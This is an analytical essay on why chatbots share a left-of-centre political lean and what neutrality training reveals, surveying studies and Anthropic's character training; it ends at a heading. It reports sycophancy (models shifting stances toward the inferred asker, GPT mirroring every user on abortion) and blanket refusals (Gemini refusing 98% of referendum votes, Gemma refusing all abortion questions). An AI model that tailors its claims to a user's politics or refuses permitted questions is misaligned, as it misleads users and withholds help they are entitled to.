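# What political neutrality training shows about the depth of political agreement among AI models

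## The shared political lean and what would make it deep

Chatbots from different companies give similar answers to contested political questions, and most of the answers fall left of centre. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and their rivals run on large language models, programs that learn to generate text from statistical patterns in enormous amounts of writing. Researchers began reporting the political pattern in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and have since found it in American, Chinese and European models. Since 2024 developers have trained and tested their models for even-handedness, which means answering requests from opposing political sides equally fully and helpfully. In 2025 the US government began requiring the models it buys to be ideologically neutral.

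Neutrality interventions are training, instructions or rules meant to make a model politically neutral. They also serve as experiments on the political agreement among models. If a little training shifts a model's political answers, the agreement may always have been shallow, though ease of retraining may be poor evidence of depth. Judging this requires knowing how developers build a chatbot, what the models agree on, and what "deep" agreement could mean.

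### How developers make a chatbot

The process starts with a base model. Developers train a network on a very large collection of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and the network stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. A base model mostly continues documents. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example that a base model asked for the capital of France is likely to continue with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany.

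Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example questions paired with the desired answers. Timoneda cites work in which about 13,000 pairs, and in one case only 1,000, were enough to teach models to follow instructions they had not seen in training. The examples only teach the model to respond to a question with an answer, since facts such as Paris being the capital of France are already in its weights.

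Preference optimisation then pushes the model towards answers that raters prefer. In the classic version, the model writes between four and nine answers to a prompt, human annotators rank them, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings and use its scores to adjust the chatbot. Some developers now skip the second model or let another language model do much of the rating. The raters need rules, and writing the rules for politics takes judgment about which questions have a right answer, whose views deserve a hearing and when the model should decline to answer. OpenAI publishes its rules as a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its rules as a constitution.

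The last stage is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The developer can use it to tell the model how to handle political questions without changing the model's weights, and can rewrite it quickly. Some companies also add filters that block a request or alter an answer. Since developers disclose only part of this process, an outsider who sees a left-leaning answer usually cannot tell which stage produced it.

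### What the surveys found

A model's stance is the position, if any, that it takes on one question, such as support for a carbon tax. Its political lean is the average direction, left or right, of its stances across many questions. Most of the evidence concerns the lean.

In the standard early survey, *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. One was the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that scores a respondent from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The chatbots averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social axis. Nearly all the other tests also put them left of centre, but the Nolan Test classed most of them as centrists, and Rozado did not settle why. Five base models also scored near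 the centre, but so did randomly chosen answers, and 42% of the base models' responses were unusable. Rozado called the base model results inconclusive.

The pattern has persisted in newer models. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found 25 of 26 in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass, with Cohere's Command R just outside it. This figure somewhat overstates the agreement. Eight of the 26 models came from OpenAI, so the results are not all independent. The quadrant also covers a wide range of positions. On the economic axis, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −6.5, while Grok 4, whose developer has tried to move its politics, scored −0.4.

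The word "libertarian" is also doubtful. Sakhawat and colleagues gave the same models a second questionnaire, SapplyValues, which scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism. Scores on the Political Compass social axis correlated with the progressivism scores (0.72) but barely with the authority scores (0.03). On the authority scale, 21 of the 26 models scored on the authoritarian side, mostly by small margins. This may help explain why *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025), which scored written responses with an automatic classifier, put six models in a liberal-authoritarian quadrant. The models' shared lean is better described as economically egalitarian and culturally progressive.

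Mild rewording of the prompt seems to have little effect on such scores, although critics have long suspected that the scores reflect the prompt's wording. When Sakhawat and colleagues gave the questionnaires to seven more models, using ten different opening phrases, differences between models accounted for at least 90% of the variation and the phrasing for less than 2%. Heavier changes to the prompt can have a much larger effect. Timoneda cites an experiment in which a persona written into the system prompt determined the answers, whatever the model.

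A more serious worry is that these tests force the model to pick an option, so it cannot give a balanced answer. GPT-4 gave no usable answer about a third of the time in Rozado's tests, mostly because it disclaimed political preferences, and the script repeated the question up to ten times. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had models write short essays on the 62 propositions and used another model to grade each essay's position. The lean was weaker but still present. By their cut-offs, 14 of the 27 models they list were both economically left and socially liberal, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 were close to the centre. Newer models tended to be further from it, with GPT-5-mini at −6.2 and −6.3. The lean was more consistent in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), which scored which arguments a model's open-ended answers mention, put first and develop at length. All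 eight models, including Grok 4, came out libertarian-left on each measure.

So the lean is not an artefact of the multiple-choice format, though its size varies with the method. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds that larger models that engage reliably with the propositions tend to be left-libertarian. It sensibly cautions against reading small displacements from the centre as a stable preference, since they mostly show that the test recovered little political signal.

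### Principles and ballots

Two models can both lean left and still disagree on many questions. The best measurement of agreement, as opposed to lean, comes from Switzerland. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 usable models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to compare themselves with candidates, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the National Council. The models clustered left of the parliament's average. Flagship models from 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3%) than politicians within a single party did (88.6%). Country of origin made no detectable difference, even between Chinese and Western models, at least when they were questioned in German.

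Barmettler then required nine leading models to answer yes or no on 48 real Swiss referenda, each presented with a summary from the official booklet. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time. On the questionnaire, the other eight had agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing ones (the average correlation between a party's place from left to right and a model's agreement with it was −0.77). On the referenda, this correlation vanished or reversed (+0.34), and five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned on the referenda.

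Part of this is probably caution rather than ideology. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties back change more often, so a model that rejects most changes will look more centrist than its answers to questions of principle suggest. By contrast, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with real votes from three parliamentary datasets and placed them mostly on the left-progressive side. A test of eight models in one country is not enough to overturn that result, and it remains unclear whether the lean carries over to concrete decisions.

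The ballots show that the models agree less than the questionnaire suggests. Models that give nearly the same answers to questions about principles can vote differently on specific bills. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on about 65% of the proposals and Grok on 6%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 28 of the 48.

### Thin and thick agreement

It is unsurprising that all chatbots condemn torture, because this is thin agreement, meaning agreement on near-universal norms. Thick agreement is agreement on specific questions that divide human societies. The distinction comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's *Thick and Thin* (2019, first published in 1994), which contrasts a minimal, universal kind of moral argument with a maximal, local kind.

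The prohibitions of slavery and torture are examples of thin norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* includes both in a core set of human rights that no government contests in public, whatever it does in secret. The same article describes a contested area beyond Walzer's minimal code that includes family law, women's rights, and social and economic rights. Abortion law is thick in this sense, and so is the Smartvote questionnaire's question of whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

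According to *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, Law & Liberty's review of the reissued book, Walzer describes the thin norms as features that recur within many thick moralities, not as a foundation from which the thick norms follow, while social democracy or market freedom "have to be defended on their own terms." With chatbots, people easily slide from "the models share human values" to "the models share the right view of the minimum wage". Agreement on a norm can also hide disagreement about cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people both reject cruel and unusual punishment, but only one thinks amputation for theft is an instance of it. Barmettler's gap between principles and ballots is similar.

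The reviewer for Law & Liberty doubts that even the thin norms are universal, because so many cultures have permitted slavery and the vile treatment of conquered enemies. That is a fair historical objection. For comparing chatbots, though, it is enough that almost nobody publicly defends slavery or torture today. People who condemn both still disagree about abortion and wages, so it is the chatbots' thick agreement that needs explaining.

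### Two explanations and an inference

The agreement may be a shared default, meaning that models give the same answer because they share data, raters or methods. Rozado mentions one possible route, that developers trained rival chatbots on text from ChatGPT, though it would be surprising if that accounted for every model in the survey. The agreement may instead reflect a convergent value, one that models would reach even from separate data and methods.

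The surveys are not enough to distinguish convergence from the effects of shared training. Barmettler found that Chinese and Western models have similar political positions, but their developers draw on overlapping web text and use similar post-training methods, which could also explain the similarity. A clean experiment would need two capable models that different teams built from unrelated writing by unrelated methods, and no commercial models come close to meeting those conditions.

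Philosophers would also disagree about whether independent reasoners could converge on a thick value at all. If distributive standards belong to particular ways of life, as Walzer holds, then the minimum wage question has no single answer for them to find. The Law & Liberty reviewer thinks that reason can rank thick cultures, and if that is right, capable reasoners might well agree on some of these questions. Anyone who rules out convergence among models in advance is taking a side in this dispute.

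Retraining looks like a way around the difficulty. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then an OpenAI chat model, on 31,848 pieces of right-leaning text, from *National Review*, Roger Scruton and machine-written answers among other sources. Two passes through this material moved the model to the right on the political tests. A left-leaning collection of similar size moved it to the left. In other words, the malleability of the stances was high, malleability being how far a stance moves for a given amount of prompting or training. Results of this kind invite an inference in three steps:

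1. Modest training moves models' political stances.
2. A stance that modest training moves is shallow.
3. Shallow agreement is a shared default and not a convergent value.

If all three claims hold, the political agreement among models is a shared default. Experiments support the claim about modest training, but the other two claims are weaker than they look. "Shallow" has several meanings, and a value can be shallow in one sense but not in another. Whether a model trained from scratch would arrive at the same value again is also a separate question from how little training it takes to overwrite that value in a finished model.

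### Five senses of depth

A stance may be deep in the sense that it holds under conversational pressure. To test this, researchers argue against the model's answer or reveal the user's politics, then count the stances that change. Argument alone seems to move models little. Barmettler cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which models kept their original stance on up to 95% of topics under argumentative pressure. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models, seven of them left-leaning, in multi-stage roleplay, and no model's score moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale.

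Models' answers depend more on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reproduced the usual left lean in six models on three instruments. When the models were told that the asker was a conservative Republican, their answers moved right, eight times as far as they moved left for a left-leaning asker. The models that initially leaned furthest left moved most. The paper interprets this as accommodation to an audience. That fits the results, but a model that already sits well to the left also has less room to move further left.

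Timoneda tested the models in conditions closer to ordinary use. In 7,500 conversations, a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT mirrored every user and Gemma refused them all. Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, while Grok accommodated only conservatives. These four patterns show little of the close agreement found in the questionnaires. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held firm with every user. Whether a model holds firm under pressure therefore depends on the topic, and a test that averages over topics will miss this.

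Depth can also mean how much retraining it takes to reverse a stance, measured in examples or computing time. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a thousand examples can be enough to teach a base model to follow instructions, and small amounts of data have large effects throughout post-training. A useful test needs a comparison, such as the retraining needed to reverse a thin norm in the same model. It also needs a control, because some of the movement that researchers credit to political training may be the effect of any further training. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that fine-tuning on politically rich text shifted scores no differently from fine-tuning on neutral text.

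A stance could be deep because it is linked to other stances. To test this, one can retrain a model on one subject and measure its answers on subjects the training didn't cover. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) did roughly this, using narrow training data that looked harmless. The starting model was firmly in the left-libertarian quadrant. Left-coded data strengthened the lean, and right-coded data erased or reversed it. One variant, labelled Music-Right, ended up in the right-authoritarian quadrant and produced strongly conservative text on social questions.

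Stances are linked, then, but the kind of link matters. If a model supported a carbon tax for reasons, that support should be linked to its views about harm and future generations, and not to its taste in music. But human writing bundles tastes with politics, so in a model that has absorbed those bundles, changing one taste or stance will shift the others too. The Music-Right result looks like bundling, so on this test it favours the shared default.

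In a fourth sense, a lean is deep if it is present in the model's internal activity. While a model processes text, its network produces patterns of numbers, and researchers look among them for a partisan direction, a pattern that separates Republican from Democratic text. The test is to apply a neutrality intervention until the model's answers sound balanced, then check whether the direction is still there and whether it still affects what the model writes. The second check is the important one because any model that predicts political text well must represent the difference between the parties in some form, so the direction's presence alone is compatible with either explanation.

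The last test is whether a stance returns after the training that changed it ends. Researchers can retrain the model until the stance reverses, continue training on unrelated material, and measure the stance again. This test probably separates the explanations best of the five, provided the later material really is unrelated. Ordinary web text or another chatbot's answers could restore an old default, which could then be mistaken for a value returning on its own.

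The table gives the prediction of each explanation in its simplest form.

| Sense of depth | If the stance is a shared default | If the stance is a convergent value |
|---|---|---|
| Holds under conversational pressure | It shifts with cues about the user | It holds whoever is asking |
| Cost to retrain | Reversal is cheap, much cheaper than for a thin norm | Reversal costs about as much as for a thin norm |
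| Links to other stances | Stances move in the bundles found in human writing | Stances move with the reasons that support them |
| Presence in internal activity | The partisan direction may remain, with little effect on balanced answers | The direction remains and still shapes what the model writes |
| Return after retraining ends | The stance stays reversed unless later data contains the old default | The stance drifts back even on unrelated data |

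## Where the shared lean comes from

Chatbots may share a lean because their developers trained them on similar text, or fine-tuned and rated them in similar ways. Either would make the lean a shared default. Or a system that learns enough about the world may end up left of centre whatever its developers do, which would make the lean a convergent value. Two findings seem to support this second possibility, though both have more ordinary explanations. Larger models have more similar preferences, and reward models that researchers trained only to favour true statements also favoured left-wing ones.

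### Larger models have more similar preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of 23 models by making each model pick the outcome it would prefer from a pair, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They also swapped the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one would cancel out.

To turn the choices into scores, they assumed that each outcome has a utility for the model, a number that varies from one query to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

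$$\Pr(\text{x over y}) = \Phi\!\left[(\mu_x - \mu_y) \,/\, \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}\,\right]$$

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the gap between the means into a probability. Equal means give 50%, and a wide gap gives a near-certain choice. Fitting this formula to the answers produced a list of 500 mean utilities for each model. The lists were more alike among models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence.

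They repeated the exercise with 150 proposals for US policy, including abolition of the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and party averages. The main dimension in a statistical summary of all the answers separated left from right, and most of the models were close together. Because Llama simulated the politicians' answers, the results are better evidence of how close the models are to one another than of how far they are from any real politician. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies the forced-choice method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but ranks people, companies and countries instead of policies.

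Some of the convergence probably comes from larger models answering more consistently. Small models choose inconsistently, so the utilities that researchers fit to their choices are noisy and cannot match closely, even if the models' underlying preferences are the same. In the same experiments, circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1% in the largest models. As choices become more consistent, measured similarity should rise even if the models' values don't change.

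Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is extensive training on overlapping data, though they did not test this by varying the data. The explanation fits the pattern, because a larger model picks up more of what is in its training text, including the opinions. They were also able to retrain a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, so the clustering is not fixed.

The convergence may also be stronger on broad preferences than on fine comparisons. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering of 50 outcomes held across these formats, but rankings within a subject changed considerably. The implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median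 factor of 2.47. They did not test the 150 policies, but choosing between two health care proposals seems more like the within-subject comparisons, which were less stable.

Not all differences in values shrink as models grow. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models (the scoring models in preference optimisation), some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data. The Gemma version scored "Love" highest as a one-word answer for the greatest thing ever, while the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest.

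Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the base models. It appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models and generally widened with size. Their measure gives more weight to words a model is likely to produce, so a large model that only gave the same top word a higher probability would also show a wider gap. The top ten words of the Llama-based reward models still included more about relationships than about achievement, so the difference is one of degree. But it persisted across two orders of magnitude in model size, whereas simple convergence with scale would predict that it shrinks.

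### The lean in the training text

Most companies keep their training text secret, but a few developers publish theirs. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their training collections do not overlap. They then used two language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

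| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
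| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political documents are a small part of every collection, and left-leaning ones outnumber right-leaning ones in each. The imbalance may be larger than the table shows, because on news articles with human labels, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the text with the models' stances on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. The correlation was 0.88, and it was already present in most of the base models. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation does not prove that the text caused the models' stances. The close similarity between the stances in the separate pretraining collections is more telling. A developer can choose entirely different documents from its rivals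 and still reproduce the lean, because they all sample the same English-language web.

Testing whether training text causes a model's political lean requires changing the text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist and right-wing material from news sites and Reddit. Left-wing text generally moved the models left on the Political Compass, and right-wing text moved them right. The largest shift they single out was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller, and neither more text nor more passes through it pushed the model to the extremes. So training text can shift a model's politics, although a modest amount of new text seldom overrides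 what the model learned first.

Feng and colleagues also tested 14 existing models, from BERT to GPT-4, without training them further, and found them in all four quadrants of the political compass. The BERT family was more socially conservative than the GPT family. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because early models were trained largely on books and later ones mainly on web text. Three years later, Sakhawat and colleagues found 25 of 26 models in a single quadrant. The earlier spread would be surprising if learning to predict text led to one kind of politics by itself. A defender of convergence could reply that many of the 2023 models were too weak to converge, and that their answers were hard to measure because BERT-type models could only fill in a blank. But the switch from books to web text explains the change without assuming convergence.

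### How post-training sets a stance

Base models are only the starting point. The most detailed study of what happens next is by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*. They took 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and put them to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many points during post-training. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They define a model's value on a topic as the average of those probabilities:

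$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_T,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\right]_{s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}}$$

Here θ is the model, T the topic, x a question on that topic, y the model's answer and s the stance. The result is three numbers that add up to one. The drift during a training stage is the value at the end minus the value at the start.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on two popular collections of example answers, neither designed to teach politics. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that a language model generated. The smallest Llama model acquired a different position on immigration from each collection. WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised that probability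 by only 0.01 and the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

The explanation is in the collections themselves. In the examples that touched on the 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's answers were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the answers and tended not to take sides. This is an example of the copying between chatbots that Rozado proposed. Alpaca's effect is less clearly political. Its answers were supportive across topics, so the shift on immigration may reflect a general tendency to be supportive that happens to look left-wing on this question.

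Preference optimisation came next and usually changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues used two standard sets of ratings and three algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO). The effect was small because the preferred and rejected answers in such data mostly take the same side and differ only in length, tone or style, and a model cannot learn a stance by comparing two answers that share it. Climate change was a partial exception. With one of the rating sets, support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, more than Alpaca had added on immigration, so the study's description of the drift as "minimal" is a little too strong.

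To test whether the data or the algorithms were responsible, researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53. PPO left it unchanged, because PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Raters can therefore shift a model's politics if the answers they compare differ politically and the algorithm allows the shift.

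Post-training can also push a model either way. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned separate versions of models towards opposite ends of a cultural scale, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each version defaulted to the side it was trained on, even when the original model had leaned the other way. The effect carried over to subjects that the training left out, such as work and family.

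These experiments test what post-training can do, and they don't show what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic did. But they suggest how developers could produce a shared lean unintentionally, by fine-tuning on similar examples or on the output of the same earlier chatbots.

### Training for truth

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, began from an earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that base models started further right and moved left after fine-tuning. That finding is in tension with the left-leaning stances that Ceron and colleagues found in newer base models, but it raised the question of which part of the training causes the shift. Developers train for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, and any of these could be moving the models.

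Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on truthfulness alone, to give high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones. They used four sources: claims about people and things from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts generated by language models. They searched these sources for political content, found it in about 2% of one and less than 1% of the others, and removed it. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-wing and one right-wing statement on the same topic. The left-wing statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four sources. Larger models usually leaned further left.

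This is the best evidence for convergence in the literature on political lean. The training contained almost no politics, and no rater expressed a political preference. If learning to tell true from false is enough to move a model left, developers who share no data might still produce left-leaning models, as long as they all train for truth. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether the reward models had merely learned wording shared by false and right-wing statements. A simple model based only on short runs of words reproduced the lean on the generated facts, but not on the other three sources.

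The truth datasets may be slanted, since even a set of true statements can favour one side by what it leaves out. Fulay and colleagues accept that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets rather than truth. For example, a reward model might learn to favour statements that sound like they come from an encyclopedia or textbook. If left-wing positions appear in that style more often in the pretraining text, the model would score them higher whether or not they are true.

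The 12 results are also far from independent confirmations, because all 12 combinations started from the same base model, Pythia. Pythia was trained on the Pile, in which Ceron and colleagues counted 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote both sides of every political pair, and a chatbot with a political lean may argue one side more credibly than the other.

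The pattern across topics also doesn't seem to come from factual knowledge. If scientific knowledge were moving the models left, the effect should be clearest on climate change. In the regression for the truth-trained models, however, the additional leftward tilt on climate change was 0.016, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.182 on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about interests and values. On taxation and the death penalty, the models favoured the right-wing statements. Scientific knowledge makes it hard to explain why models would lean left on unions but right on taxes.

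Researchers could test the convergence reading directly by repeating the training on a base model that learned from right-leaning text. If models lean left because they converge on the truth, that model should lean left too.

### Similarity before post-training

Post-training can shift a model's political lean in either direction, yet models from different companies end up with similar leans. Perhaps the similarity already exists in the base models and post-training only exposes it. Several studies in 2026 examined this possibility in nonpolitical answers.

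Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked models for metaphors. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand general examples, including 30 that showed the form of a metaphor but covered none of the test topics. The model soon favoured certain metaphors, such as time as a river. When they added a single example comparing time to a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to learn it. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences that the base model already has.

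The base models' most common metaphors sometimes differed. When the researchers opened the prompt with a cheerful assistant's phrase, Llama's base model called time a river in 87% of cases, while the base models of OLMo and Qwen most often called it a thief. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow.

In an even simpler test, Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool, a vegetable and so on, in one word. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees. In three sets of open models with published checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning moved the models towards the common answers more than any other training step, but the base models already favoured those answers. Given about six popular candidates in each category, the base models ranked the most common one first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Fine-tuning sometimes added new preferences. When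 asked to pick any word, the largest OLMo base model never said "serendipity", the favourite of the 105 models, but after fine-tuning "serendipity" was its top answer.

Metaphors and trees are very different topics from abortion law. If political stances behave the same way, though, the model learns a ranking of possible answers from web text, and fine-tuning makes it commit to one near the top. That would reconcile the results of Ceron and colleagues with those of Bhatia and colleagues. The lean can be present in the base model as a tendency, while whether the model states it or stays neutral depends on the fine-tuning examples.

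How remarkable the similarity is depends on the baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a prominent claim that models have collapsed into near-identical thinking. The original study converted answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. These scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Some excess similarity remained, with about two to three times as many pairs above 0.8 as in this new baseline, but much of the apparent collapse came from answering the same question in the same style.

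They also point out that the original study had no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may be copying a human habit. Parikh's one-word answers allow a rough comparison with people, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of people's first responses. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004, and a more diverse group would probably have given even more varied answers.

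Barmettler found that agreement among flagship models was far above chance, but less than four percentage points above the agreement within a single Swiss party. Much of the agreement between two respondents can be predicted from knowing that both lean left, so only the small excess over the party's level needs an explanation beyond that shared lean.

### What agreement from a common cause is worth

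Agreement among many models is stronger evidence that they are right when the models are more independent. Suppose ten advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and all ten say yes. If their errors are independent and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds that yes is correct are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If all ten got their answer from one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, the same as with a single adviser.

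Chatbots fall between these cases, and the evidence suggests they are closer to the newspaper. Their developers draw on the same web, where even separately collected datasets contain similar stances, and some fine-tune their models on the output of other developers' models. A web with more left-leaning than right-leaning text would produce left-leaning models whether or not the left is correct about the minimum wage. Because the models are about equally likely to agree either way, their agreement is very weak evidence about who is correct.

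Models that agree because they trained on the same text are not necessarily wrong. Shared text is also why they agree that Paris is the capital of France. Countless writers had their own ways of knowing that fact, so the text is reliable and the models' agreement is some evidence for it. On thick questions, the writers disagree, and the balance of documents depends heavily on who publishes online and on what developers keep in the training data.

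A common cause is equally poor evidence that the lean was inevitable. Because the models were trained on similar data with similar methods, we can't tell from their agreement whether different data or methods would have led to the same stances. Experiments that changed the training text or the fine-tuning did change the stances, but most used small or early models, and none used a wholly independent body of writing. Settling the question requires deliberately changing what produces the models' answers, not just counting more chatbots that agree. The largest such changes in commercial models are the ones developers have made to pursue neutrality.

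## Neutrality as developers define, train and measure it

A developer that promises a politically neutral chatbot could mean any of three things. The chatbot could have no lean, so that the stances it takes when pressed do not fall mostly on one side. It could have a lean but not voice it (reticence), as many judges and schoolteachers do. Or it could serve both sides equally well (even-handedness), for instance by writing equally good speeches for a Republican and a Democrat.

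People can have one of these without the others. A barrister with strong political views can argue equally well for either side and never mention those views at work. A sincere centrist may write poor speeches for a party whose arguments she has never taken seriously.

Neutrality can mean reticence, even-handedness or the absence of a lean, and only the last directly concerns a model's stances. Developers have mostly trained and tested for the first two, so an intervention can meet its developer's standard without changing any stance. The inference from retraining starts from the premise that modest training changes stances, but evidence that training made a chatbot more neutral may not support that premise.

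Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed a definition that critics could check without trusting a developer. An answer on a controversial topic is neutral if as many people as possible on each side would say that it fairly includes their perspective, and if the same percentage of each side approves. He calls this maximum equal approval. Both conditions are necessary, since an answer that only 5% of each side accepts has equal approval but is useless. Stray rejects the rule that a machine must have no effect on beliefs, because it would have to lie whenever the truth might change someone's mind. He also rejects the rule that it must state only facts, because it can still mislead by choosing among them. His definition is a form of even-handedness judged by people from both sides, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have mainly used language models as judges.

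### How Anthropic trains Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes character training. The company writes a list of traits in the first person, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model towards answers that fit them, which earn a higher reward. Anthropic has included political traits since early 2024, well before the US government's neutrality rules, but it published this account under political pressure. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, notes that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology.

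Most of the seven example traits describe reticence. In one, the model answers so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. In another, it is "generally happy to offer opinions" but withholds its views on topics such as abortion, gun control and immigration because giving them is not its place. A model could fit that description and still have opinions on those topics. A trait about respecting traditional values alongside progressive ones comes closest to describing a different outlook, but it too concerns what the model acknowledges in conversation. None of the seven requires the model to move its stance on any policy towards the centre.

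Anthropic also uses the system prompt of its consumer app to instruct Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. The standard for that last task is the Ideological Turing Test, which a speaker passes by describing a side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. Anthropic says these instructions make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. Businesses that build their own products on Claude can leave them out.

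One instruction is to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Someone therefore has to decide where consensus exists, and that decision separates thin norms, which the model may affirm, from thick questions, on which it should stay balanced. A developer could reclassify a question, and so change how the model answers it, without changing the stance the model would take if forced to choose.

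### The paired-prompt test

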